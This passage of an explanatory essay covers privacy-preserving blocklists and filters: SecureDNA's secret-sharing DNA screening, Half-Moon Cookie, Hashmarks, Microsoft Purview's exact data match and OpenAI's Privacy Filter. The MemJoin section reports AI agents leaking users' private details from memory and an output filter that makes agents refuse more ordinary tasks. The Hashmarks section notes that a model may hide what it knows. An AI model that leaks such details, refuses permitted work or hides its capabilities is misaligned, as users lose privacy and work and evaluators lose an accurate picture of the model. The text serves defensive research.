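The enforcer does not see what a user is checking, and users cannot read the list. Unlike an iPhone under Apple's plan, the user's device gets the result of the check, because it has to block the item or display a warning. If there is a match, the device also receives proof of who submitted the entry and proof that the same entry is on everyone else's list. A user who thinks the entry is wrong can show these proofs to anyone, such as a journalist or a judge, who can verify them with public information.

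This would largely answer the objection that nobody outside Apple could check its list, at least for entries that matched something. To check the rest, Thomas and colleagues propose "privileged" auditors, who can see the whole list and possibly the original harmful material. The list could then also leak from any of these auditors.

The researchers assume that curators and the enforcer may cheat, but only in ways that others could not detect. They also assume that users may try to learn what is on the list but do not tamper with the software. A phishing gang could therefore pose as an ordinary user and check whether its own pages were listed.

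Thomas and colleagues use cryptographic hashes because perceptual hashes allow engineered collisions. The main drawback is that cryptographic hashes can't match near copies. They built one version to save time and another to save space, and describe the faster one as nearly real-time. They take no position on whether anyone should use either version.

### Half-Moon Cookie

*Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) describes a more recent protocol that restores approximate matching. It is applied to malicious software, which criminals often alter slightly to avoid detection. A sender wants to email a program, a server holds a secret blocklist, and the recipient wants to know that the program has passed a check against that list.

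1. The sender's computer and the server jointly compute a hash that stays similar when the program changes slightly. They then test whether it is close to any entry on the blocklist. The server does not see the program, and the sender does not see the list.
2. If nothing is close, the server adds a token for the program to a list of approved items. The token does not reveal what the program is.
3. Before opening the program, the recipient privately checks that its token is still on the approved list. This takes much less computation than the first check.

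The third step deals with entries the server adds to the blocklist after the sender's check. If the server signed approved programs, a signature would remain valid even after someone discovered the program was malicious. A list of approvals lets the server withdraw its approval of that program.

A dishonest sender could submit the hash of a harmless program and then send a malicious one. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues compute the hash inside a garbled circuit, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties run a calculation together without showing each other their inputs. They trust the recipient to hash the program correctly because the recipient benefits from the check.

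Garbled circuits are slow and use a lot of network traffic for large files, so the researchers split the calculation into parts, some of them reusable. For an email attachment of 194 kilobytes, a typical size, hashing it in a single circuit would have taken 231 times as long as their method and used 43,505 times as much network traffic. They also save work by replacing the full blocklist with a smaller set of representative hashes, each of which covers everything within a certain distance. This causes some false matches and missed matches.

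The sender learns the outcome because the protocol stops if the program is too close to an entry. After a rejection, the sender knows that something similar is on the list, but not which entry caused it.

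## Secret lists of dangerous knowledge

Half-Moon Cookie hides its blocklist so that criminals can't find out which malicious programs it will catch. Other lists need hiding because a reader could use the entries to do harm. A leaked list of private phone numbers hurts the people on it, while a leaked list of biological threats could endanger people with no connection to the list.

SecureDNA, a free service that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, holds a list of this kind. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and a few of the possible orders would help the buyer make a dangerous pathogen. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports that members of an industry consortium voluntarily check an estimated 80% of the world's DNA production. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering,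 and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) notes that no law required these checks.

Both the orders and the list have to stay secret. An order may contain a trade secret, so customers don't want an outside body to read it. Someone who knew exactly what was on the list could try to design an order that avoided it. Baum and colleagues also worry that putting a newly discovered threat on a public list would signal that it should be taken seriously.

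Ordinary hashing would protect neither. The shortest entries hold only 60 bits of information, which allows about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible values. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second would need about 37 years to try them all, but a thousand such machines would need only 13 days. A keyed hash is no better if the DNA company and the holder of the list both have to know the key. SecureDNA therefore uses an OPRF, the technique behind Google's password check:

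1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and blinds each one.
2. Several keyservers apply a secret key to the blinded pieces without seeing what they are.
3. The software removes the blinding, which leaves a keyed hash of each piece, and sends the hashes to a separate database server.
4. That server compares them with the keyed hashes of the listed hazards and answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

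The answer is final for a laboratory's own DNA printer, but a company can treat it as advice. The server also signs a dated record of how many pieces it checked and which version of the list it used. The company can keep this record as proof that it screened the order.

### Splitting the key

Relying on a single keyserver would be dangerous. Anyone who controlled it and obtained the hashes could test every possible piece against them, and so read both the list and the orders. If it broke down, every company that depended on it would have to stop work. SecureDNA splits the key among several keyservers using threshold secret sharing, which Apple also planned to use for its safety vouchers. With enough shares, Apple could have put the user's key together, whereas SecureDNA's keyservers never assemble their key because they can apply it while it is still in pieces.

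This example uses the small numbers from Google's password check. The item is 4, the blinding exponent is 3 and the key is 5, and all results are modulo 23. The powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, so the exponents matter only modulo 11.

Suppose any two of three keyservers should be enough. Their shares are the heights of the line *y* = 5 + 4*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, taken modulo 11. The heights are 9, 13 and 17, so the shares are 9, 2 and 6. A line's height at 0 is always twice its height at 1 minus its height at 2, so server 1 multiplies its share by 2 and server 2 multiplies its share by −1, which is the same as 10 modulo 11.

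1. The company blinds the item as before (4³ leaves a remainder of 18) and sends 18 to servers 1 and 2.
2. Server 1 multiplies its share, 9, by 2. It raises 18 to the power 18 and returns the remainder, 6.
3. Server 2 multiplies its share, 2, by 10. It raises 18 to the power 20 and returns the remainder, 12.
4. The company multiplies the two replies. The result is 72, which leaves a remainder of 3.
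5. It removes the blinding by raising 3 to the power 4, which leaves 12.

A single server with the whole key would also have returned 3. Multiplying the replies adds their exponents, and 18 + 20 is 38, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Together the servers applied the key, although neither held all of it or could determine that the item was 4.

Baum and colleagues ran their prototype on three keyservers, but they illustrate the design with five, any three of which can together answer a query. A thief who broke into two of the five would learn nothing about the key, and the service would keep running if two failed.

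In the full design, the keyservers would generate the key jointly, so that it never existed on any one machine, and would regularly replace their shares, so that a thief couldn't collect them one at a time. Neither feature was in use when Sherman and colleagues reviewed the system. SecureDNA told them that a future update would change how it generates the key, and that it could make a new key and rebuild the database instead of replacing shares.

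### Who writes the list

Baum and colleagues write that, by design, no one knows the whole list in readable form. They envision a system in which scientists who spot a new threat could add it through the keyservers without telling anyone else what it was.

The system they describe involves less secrecy. SecureDNA's staff watch for newly published threats and changes to government lists, then choose the pieces to block. They have the keyservers hash these pieces and send the results to the database. At the time of the 2024 paper, every entry concerned a publicly known hazard. A later version might accept threats known only to the scientist who reported them and one approved curator, who would still have to read each entry to check it.

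| Who | What they hold | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | Its customers' orders | Whether an order matches the list |
| One keyserver | A share of the key | How many pieces a company checks |
| Database server | Keyed hashes of the list | Which hashes match, and whether two orders share a piece |
| Enough keyservers together | The means to use the key | The list and past orders, if they also have the hashes and guess correctly |
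| Curator | The hazards in readable form | Nothing about orders |

SecureDNA has not eliminated the readable list. The team says it can quickly rebuild the database from scratch with a new key, and to do that, somebody must have kept the entries or be able to collect them again. But neither the DNA companies nor the servers that continuously answer queries hold the readable entries.

Genuine researchers sometimes need listed material, so a laboratory's biosafety officer can sign a token that exempts the laboratory from particular entries. To use the token, a researcher also needs a physical security key or a one-time code, and the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. These precautions seem sensible, but a collection of such tokens would show which laboratories work with which hazards.

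Baum and colleagues also suggest keeping the hashes of past orders, with the old keys divided among trusted parties. After a catastrophe, those parties could release the keys so that investigators could search for the source. The archive would become much more dangerous if the trusted parties were careless or dishonest.

### Why exact matching works here

The OPRF's exact matching is a serious drawback with photographs but less of a problem with DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet and no punctuation, spelling or layout. Software can cut any DNA order into fixed-length pieces and compare them one by one.

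A listed hazard may still work after small changes to its sequence, so SecureDNA predicts many of the variants that would probably still work and lists each as a separate entry. According to SecureDNA's *Manuscripts*, a page of research summaries, laboratory tests on a virus that infects bacteria helped the team work out which pieces of sequence it could protect reliably this way. The difficult scientific judgement comes before the hashing, and the query only has to test whether two strings are identical.

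The team also removes entries that occur in harmless genes. The older method checks orders for similarity to known hazards and raises so many false alarms that companies need experts to review the results. SecureDNA's curators do much of that work in advance, once for all companies.

Removing harmless matches from the list prevents many false alarms. When the team left them in for a test on real orders, about 4% of the sequences matched at least one entry. About two-thirds of those sequences matched only entries that the curators would normally have removed.

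### Speed and accuracy

The test covered more than 150,000 pieces of DNA, totaling 67 million letters, from companies in the United States, Europe and China. SecureDNA would have refused 0.41% of the pieces and flagged another 0.91% without refusing them. Six million of the letters encoded computer data rather than anything biological, and none of the orders containing them triggered a flag.

Baum and colleagues report no random false alarms, because every refused sequence was closely related to the hazard it matched. But by their figures, nearly four in ten refusals were for a close relative of a listed hazard, not the hazard itself, so the result depends on whether those count as errors. They argue that almost all of these relatives can also cause disease, so a laboratory working with them should already have permission. A researcher whose order the system refused might disagree, but these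 mistakes are far less arbitrary than two celebrities' portraits having the same hash.

The researchers say much less about missed matches. They used private data to run tests with known hazards and lightly disguised sequences, but the paper gives no detection rate for them. They also expect the list to become less useful as AI design tools learn to produce hazards unlike anything on it. Hash lists of abuse images already have this problem with AI image generators.

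Checking an order of typical length takes less time than most web pages take to load. The prototype could screen 10 billion DNA letters a year and cost about $8,000 a year to run. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware would raise this capacity to several trillion letters a year, enough for the whole world's production for the next five years. A $50 Raspberry Pi can run the customer's side of the software for a laboratory's own DNA printer.

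### Why query limits matter

The keyservers have to help anyone with a legitimate order, however well they protect the key. Someone with unlimited lookups could use this help to test guesses against the hidden list, so the keyservers limit how many pieces each company can check in a day.

These limits are much more effective here than they would be for phone numbers because there are far more possible entries. An attacker who gained the use of a system that handles three trillion checks a year would need about 380,000 years to try all 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible values of the shortest entries, compared with a little over a day to try every ten-digit phone number.

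But an attacker with some idea of what to look for doesn't need to try everything. The key-recovery experiment on GPT-Neo succeeded in a similar way, by working through a long secret in small parts. SecureDNA also changes its selection of variants from time to time and rehashes the list, so anything an attacker has learned about the variants goes out of date, but the main entries have to stay. This defence would not work for a blocklist of phone numbers, since Fernando's number has no variants to rotate.

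When an order matches a publicly known hazard, the system reports to the company which part matched and what it resembles. SecureDNA told Sherman and colleagues that companies and their customers demand this information, and that it treats new hazards differently. An explanation makes it easier for a customer to dispute a refusal, but each one also reveals a little of the list.

### The 2026 security analysis

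Sherman and colleagues presented their analysis at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They studied version 1.0.8 of the software, about 64,000 lines of code. They worked out the protocols partly by reading the code, because the published descriptions were too vague to analyse. They then used a program that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run, including runs in which an attacker controls the network.

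They found weaknesses in the protocols around the OPRF but did not break the cryptography. Customers' orders appeared to stay secret even if the network connection was insecure. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used one of the weaknesses to get past the query limits. They rated the risk as low, partly because the attacker would first have had to compromise or impersonate part of the system. Version 1.1.0 corrected one of the protocols with a change of about five lines of code, which they had proposed and checked with the same program.

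Earlier proofs had not revealed the problem because they covered only the OPRF, not the query limits on which the list's secrecy depends. The same could easily happen with an output filter if its designers proved only that its matching protocol was secure.

SecureDNA replied that it relies mainly on monitoring to catch suspicious behaviour, using software it has not published. Sherman and colleagues had not seen this software and could not assess it. They accepted that monitoring offers significant protection but argued that it is expensive to keep up for years and should not be the first line of defence.

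The two sides also disagreed about how much the list's secrecy matters. Sherman and colleagues report that the SecureDNA team considered it not very important, since public documents already describe all known hazards except a few new ones that are not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues still regard secrecy as an important goal, and point out that a much simpler design would be enough if the list did not have to be secret.

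SecureDNA's position is reasonable for its 2024 list, when every entry was public. It would be harder to defend if the foundation began accepting secret entries, because the cryptography is most useful for those and they would do the most damage if they leaked.

### Cryptography that may need replacing

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards are meant to resist future quantum computers. Until somebody identifies the algorithms, we cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect SecureDNA or the other hashing and matching protocols that protect blocklists.

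SecureDNA's OPRF relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Anyone who solved it could work out the key and test guesses without limit. The NIST standards do not include a replacement OPRF, and the SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that it doubted any quantum-resistant version would be fast and compact enough.

*Efficient Distributed Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions from LWE* (Propson, 2023) describes one possible design for such a version, a DNA screening protocol based on lattice mathematics, which many post-quantum systems use. LWE stands for "learning with errors". Anyone can work out a set of unknown numbers from enough simple equations about them, but nobody knows a practical method if every equation contains a small random error.

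In Propson's protocol, the company hides its item among equations of this kind. Each server applies its part of the key and adds noise. The company adds up the replies and rounds the result to remove the errors. If a value falls too close to the point where rounding changes direction, the final hash can be wrong and the system may miss a match. The designer can make this as rare as they like by calculating with larger numbers.

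The key is the sum of all the servers' parts, so every server has to answer, whereas SecureDNA can keep running without some of its keyservers. Propson's security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and Propson leaves high efficiency and a way to check the servers' answers to future work. The protocol is far from ready for SecureDNA to install.

In November 2026, Anthropic shared results about lattice cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) distinguishes between structured lattices, which the NIST standards use, and unstructured ones. The results include a quantum attack on some structured lattices, but it is far too slow to threaten the standards at present. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind them. This is mildly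 encouraging for Propson's protocol, which uses unstructured lattices. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to these results.

### Hashmarks

Hashing can also keep dangerous answers secret when developers test what their models know. Developers usually do this with benchmarks, published sets of questions and correct answers. On a subject such as biological weapons, the answers would amount to a handbook. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes publishing the questions in readable form and the answers only as hashes.

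1. Several experts write questions in their field. Each expert hashes the answers, using the question as the salt, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the answers. The experts hash their own answers and return them, leaving a blank where they are unsure.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
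4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers in the same way and counts the matches.

With Hashmarks, the auditor can check that the experts agree without reading their answers. The readable answers stay with the experts, who already knew them, and nobody needs to compile them. SecureDNA's curators, however, have to see the entries they prepare.

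Anyone can download the hashes and test guesses against them, with no secret key required and no server to limit the number of attempts. The protection comes from deliberately slow hashing. Bricman suggests memory-intensive settings that would take an ordinary processor core about a minute per hash. Testing 100,000 possible answers to one question would then take about 69 days on one core, and the salts prevent the attacker from reusing the results for the next question. The memory requirement makes it harder to speed up the search with specialised chips.

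A determined attacker could still rent a thousand cores and test those 100,000 answers in less than two hours. Bricman accepts this and aims to make guessing so expensive that attackers would prefer other ways of finding the information.

The proposal has other limits, most of which Bricman sets out in the paper:

- Each question needs a single short answer that everyone would write in the same way, such as a standard name. The answer must also be obscure, because anyone can crack a yes-or-no question with two hashes.
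- A language model that rarely gets the answer right first time may still produce good guesses, which an attacker can test in order of likelihood.
- The readable questions may draw attention to dangerous subjects. Mixing in less sensitive questions would make this less likely, but if only a tenth were truly dangerous, a model could score 90% and miss all of them.
- A model may hide what it knows, and a developer may lie about the score.

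It is unclear whether anyone has adopted the idea. Bricman presents it as a proposal and does not report that anyone has built a benchmark this way or that any developer has used one.

Hashmarks is designed to evaluate models, not to filter their outputs. It would be impractical as a filter because any single word in a reply might be a listed answer, and each question acts as a separate salt, so every word would have to be hashed once per question. Checking a 300-word reply against a benchmark of 1,000 questions would take 300,000 hashes, or about 208 days on one core. A developer running the benchmark normally computes only 1,000 hashes, which takes about 17 hours.

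### From fixed answers to free text

SecureDNA and Hashmarks both depend on turning a dangerous idea into a fixed string before hashing it. SecureDNA's scientists can predict many of the working variants of a sequence, and Bricman's experts choose questions that have only one acceptable answer. Chatbot users, however, can ask anything, and the model can explain the same dangerous procedure as a recipe, a story or a table in another language.

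Listing the possible phrasings in advance would quickly become impossible. A sentence with ten important words, each with two synonyms, has 59,049 versions even if the word order stays the same. Ippolito and colleagues had the same doubt about blocking memorised passages, even though those have an original wording to start from.

Parts of SecureDNA's design would still suit a text filter that looks for short items in a standard format, such as phone numbers or secret keys. Several independent organisations could each hold a share of the key to a blocklist, so that neither the developer nor any one of them could test guesses alone. The limit on queries would still have to be strict for phone numbers, but could be much looser for long, random secret keys.

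Filters for memorised text could also borrow the practice of removing entries that occur in harmless material. This would have removed "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" from the list that Ippolito and colleagues used. But somebody would have to decide which material was harmless, and dangerous passages that shared wording with harmless ones would become harder to catch.

None of this would help a filter recognise an idea in unfamiliar words. The filter would need the equivalent of a perceptual hash for meaning, and anyone who stole a list of such hashes might be able to work out roughly what each entry was about.

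## Filters that leave the list with the customer or keep none

A hospital already has an exact list of the patient details a filter should look for, because its database holds every name, birth date and insurance number that staff should not send to outsiders. Dangerous ideas are harder to list, since a chatbot can explain them in endless ways. A software supplier needs some form of the hospital's list to search for those details, though it may not need a readable one.

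Microsoft offers such a service, exact data match, in Purview, its set of tools for controlling business data. Purview's data loss prevention (DLP) rules scan a company's documents and messages and can stop people from sharing sensitive ones. A standard rule looks for a pattern, such as nine digits near the words "social security", and flags every number that fits. With exact data match, a company can flag only the numbers in its own records, which reduces false alarms, according to Microsoft's *Create and manage exact data match sensitive info types*. The list can have up to 100 million rows, and the company can refresh it daily.

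### How a customer hashes its own records

Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* and Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table* describe the process:

1. The customer exports its records as a table, with a row for each person and a column for each field, such as Social Security number, name and date of birth.
2. A Microsoft program running on the customer's computer salts and hashes the values. It generates the salt itself unless the customer supplies one.
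3. The customer uploads the hashes. Microsoft recommends hashing on one computer and uploading from another, so that the readable table never sits on a machine with an internet connection. The customer copies both the hash file and the salt file to the second computer.
4. Purview scans the customer's documents and emails for anything that looks like a Social Security number, and compares the hash of each candidate with the table.
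5. If a number matches, Purview looks nearby for other details about the same person, such as a surname or birth date. The more it finds, the more confident it is in the match.

The last step matters because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers. If a hospital had a million patients, about one in 1,000 random nine-digit order numbers would also be some patient's Social Security number. With a full table of 100 million rows, about one in ten would be. The hashes would match correctly, but the documents would have nothing to do with the patients. Requiring a patient's surname in the same sentence makes a coincidental match much less likely.

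Customers can tell Purview to ignore dashes and capitalisation in a field. But the main item has to follow a pattern that Purview already recognises, so the service would probably miss a number written out in words.

### Who has the salt

According to Microsoft, exact data match lets customers protect their data while "not sharing it with anyone, including Microsoft". This is true of the readable table, but whether Microsoft could recover the values from their hashes depends on who has the salt.

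Under the upload instructions, customers put the salt file on the computer that connects to Microsoft, but the instructions don't specify whether the salt leaves that computer. When Microsoft announced the salts, its employee Sean McNeill wrote in *Exact Data Match Upcoming News* (2020) that the service hashes the data it scans "in the same manner" as the customer's table. It can't do this without the salt, so Microsoft's systems must be able to use the salt, at least during a scan.

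A customer who supplies a salt enters a single value, which suggests that the whole table uses the same salt. Anyone with the hashes and that salt could recover the Social Security numbers by guessing. Microsoft does not name the hash function, so it is unclear how long this would take.

The other fields are even easier to guess. A century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates. Because Purview checks whether a number and a name belong to the same person, the table has to record which hashes go together. An attacker who reversed the hashes would get whole patient records.

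Microsoft already hosts many of the emails and documents that Purview scans, so its software can read any patient's number in them. Hashing still adds protection for patients whose details appear only in the hospital's own database, mainly against an outsider who steals the table of hashes without the salt.

In *Regarding Exact Data Matches (EDM)*, a 2021 forum thread started by the customer Rhul1545, Martin Berzin of Microsoft explained that the company also encrypts the uploaded hashes, keeps them in the same region and deletes the old ones after each new upload. But a copy of the hash file also remains on the customer's side, so if the hospital never clears its uploading computer, a thief could find the hashes and the salt there together.

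### What Purview checks in Copilot

Purview also has DLP rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and other Microsoft office software (a different product from GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant). These rules mostly control what goes into the assistant. A Microsoft page current in April 2026 describes what they cover.

| Material | What the rules check |
|---|---|
| Text typed into a prompt | Built-in and custom types of sensitive data |
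| Files uploaded with a prompt | Nothing |
| Stored files and emails | Whether they have a restricted sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential" |
| Copilot's reply | No check listed |

If a prompt contains a restricted type of data, Copilot either refuses to answer or answers without searching the web, depending on the rule. Microsoft (2025) planned to make these prompt checks generally available from late March 2026, but the April page still listed them as a preview. If a stored file has a restricted label, Copilot does not use its contents but may still cite it. The label rules do not cover emails sent before 2025 or calendar invitations. For files, they originally applied only to those in Microsoft's online storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from mid-April they would also apply to Word,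 Excel and PowerPoint files stored elsewhere, including on users' devices.

It is unclear whether a hospital can use its hashed patient list even for prompts. The prompt rules accept custom types, and Microsoft describes exact data match as a way to create one. But Copilot is not on Microsoft's list of places where DLP supports exact data match, which includes email, Teams chats, online storage and devices.

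The documentation describes no such check for replies, so exact data match is not an output filter for Copilot. If a spreadsheet of patients has no restricted label, Copilot can repeat a number from it. The damage should usually stay within the hospital, because Copilot can draw only on files that the user has permission to open. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Copilot Chat use content that a label rule should have blocked.

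When Copilot refuses a prompt, it shows the user a message saying that the request contains sensitive information. With a pattern rule, the message reveals only that the text looked like, say, a Social Security number. If exact data match worked on prompts, the same message could confirm that the number belonged to a patient.

### A detector without a list

A developer can avoid holding a list of people altogether by looking for kinds of data instead. OpenAI (2026) released a free model for this in April, called Privacy Filter. It marks eight kinds of data:

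- names of private people
- private addresses
- private email addresses
- private phone numbers
- private web addresses
- private dates, such as dates of birth
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords and the keys that programs use

The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can remove personal details from a text without sending it to anyone.

Privacy Filter reads a passage once and labels every token, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. Each label marks the token as ordinary text or as the beginning, middle, end or whole of an item in one of eight kinds of data, which makes 33 possible labels. In "Call Ben Morgan", "Ben" begins a private person's name and "Morgan" ends it. The software then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, so that a name can't end before it has begun. Developers can adjust this step to catch more items, but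 this also produces more false alarms.

OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token. It then replaced the part that writes text with one that assigns labels, and let the model use the words on both sides of each token. The last stage of training used public text and artificial examples with personal details marked. Where the public text lacked these marks, a larger OpenAI model added them.

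### How accurate it is

OpenAI published the model's precision (the share of flagged tokens that are personal data) and recall (the share of personal data that the model flags) on three test datasets.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General text in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| The same text with corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Passwords and keys in program code, with corrected labels | 75.0% | 96.5% |
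| Legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| The same questions, after extra training on a tenth of the training examples | 96.3% | 96.0% |

The corrections to the first test were very unlikely to lower the model's score. OpenAI had another of its models review items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the test data had not marked, and excluded about 10,000 that seemed to be real personal data. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all 100. OpenAI also tried reviewing the items that Privacy Filter had apparently missed, but human reviewers agreed with only 85% of those decisions, so it still counted those items as errors.

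The model depends heavily on context. In short artificial examples, it caught 91.9% of private phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the number. It caught 57.4% when the phrase came afterwards and 31.8% when the number stood alone. A chatbot reply containing only a phone number would therefore be hard to check unless the filter also processed the user's question. Items are also harder to find when their digits are spelled out as words.

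OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, work less well in some languages and remove the names of public bodies or places. The company recommends human review for medical, legal and other sensitive uses, and does not claim that the model guarantees anonymity.

### A shop's number and a private one

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The pharmacy's number is 123 456 7890." A detector that removes every phone number would block this whether the number belongs to the pharmacy or to Fernando, the Spanish engineer.

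OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to be more selective. Its phone number label covers only numbers associated with a private person, so it should leave a shop's number alone. But both replies present the number as a pharmacy's, so the model would probably leave both alone. Better training would not solve this, because the replies have identical wording and differ only in who answers the phone.

OpenAI's test on legal and medical questions counts only the asker's details as personal data, so the model lost marks whenever it flagged somebody else's. A little extra training largely fixed this, because the text usually shows who is asking and the model could learn a general rule about whose details to remove. To teach it that a particular number is Fernando's, however, OpenAI would have to train it on that number, which would amount to storing the number in the model.

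OpenAI seems to use the two approaches at different stages. It says it uses Privacy Filter to mask personal information before training (OpenAI, 2025), and it separately lets people ask it to remove their details from ChatGPT's answers. Its suggested uses for the public version are mostly similar, such as cleaning documents, logs and training data, and do not specifically include checking a chatbot's replies.

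Privacy Filter may retain traces of its training examples, as the classifiers for abuse images may, but it contains no list of people for a thief to steal. A careless developer could still create one, because the software can output a file containing the text of every item it found, labelled by kind. A developer who kept these files would gradually collect the names, phone numbers and passwords from every document they had cleaned.

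### Telling the filter what is allowed

Some disclosures contain no single item that a detector would recognise as sensitive. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that remember earlier conversations. In one invented case, a user asks an agent to tell a letting office about a new payment date. Four earlier conversations, read together, show that the user is repaying rent arrears at a particular neighbourhood centre. The letting office doesn't need to know this, but the agent may mention it.

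The MemJoin benchmark contains 288 such cases. Six systems for managing an agent's memory ran each case three times, with the same small language model writing the answers. Of the 5,184 answers, 546 fully disclosed the secret by connecting the user with the service, the place and the date.

The researchers then gave the finished answers to a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which acted as an output filter. It could keep an answer, delete parts of it or replace it with a refusal, but could not add anything. They told it what the task was, who would receive the answer and why, and what that recipient was allowed to know, but they did not give it the secret.

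| Result across the six systems | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that fully disclosed the secret | 546 | 5 |
| Refusals on ordinary tasks | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Tasks completed where privacy was a requirement | 21.4% | 54.8% |

The filter cut full disclosures by about 99%, but the agents refused all or part of an ordinary task in roughly three more answers out of every hundred. They also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was small enough to be chance. The model that wrote the answers completed few tasks even without the filter, so the test shows little about how much useful work a stronger agent would lose.

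GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three models that graded the answers, which weakens the grading, although at least two had to agree before an answer counted as a disclosure. Yang and colleagues have not yet had people check the answers systematically or tested the filter with real users.

Another part of the study shows why the information about the task was so useful. For two of the memory systems, a model masked names, places, dates and other personal details in the stored memories without knowing the task. This eliminated the cases that repeatedly disclosed the secret, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 15–19% to under 4%. The comparison with the output filter is not exact, because masking changed what the agent could read, whereas the filter edited finished answers. Still, an agent needs details such as names and dates for ordinary tasks like arranging an appointment.

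The filter in MemJoin needed no list of secrets, but it needed rules about what each recipient could know. The researchers wrote these for every case, naming the fields that the answer should include and those it should leave out. In a real product, somebody would have to supply them. If a rule says that the letting office must not hear about the user's rent arrears, whoever stores the rule can learn from it that the user has rent arrears. A rule that the office may receive only the new payment date is safer, but someone has to write one for each kind of task.

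Such rules would not solve Fernando's problem. A filter could let the chatbot give customers only the pharmacy's number, but it would still have to check whether the number in the reply was the pharmacy's.

### Removal requests

| | Exact data match | Detecting kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody stores | Readable records at the customer, and hashes at Microsoft | A trained model, but no list of people |
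| What it may wrongly block | Unrelated numbers that happen to match a record | Any harmless item that looks like personal data |
| A request about one person's number | Add the number to the table | Cannot single it out without further training |

A detector can protect people who never ask, perhaps because they don't know that a chatbot gives out their number, whereas an exact list helps only those whose details are already on it. Microsoft suggests using both methods in the same DLP rule, with exact data match raising an alert after a few matches with the customer's records and the pattern search looking for larger numbers of similar items. Combining them catches more but still requires someone to keep the list.

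Exact data match also works best when the customer already has the records. A hospital can protect all its patients without each of them submitting a request. A public chatbot has no customer with a list of everyone who wants privacy, so each person has to approach the developer. Fernando could hash his number on his own phone, much as StopNCII.org's users do with their pictures. But a developer with the salt could still recover the number, and would need to see proof that it was his.
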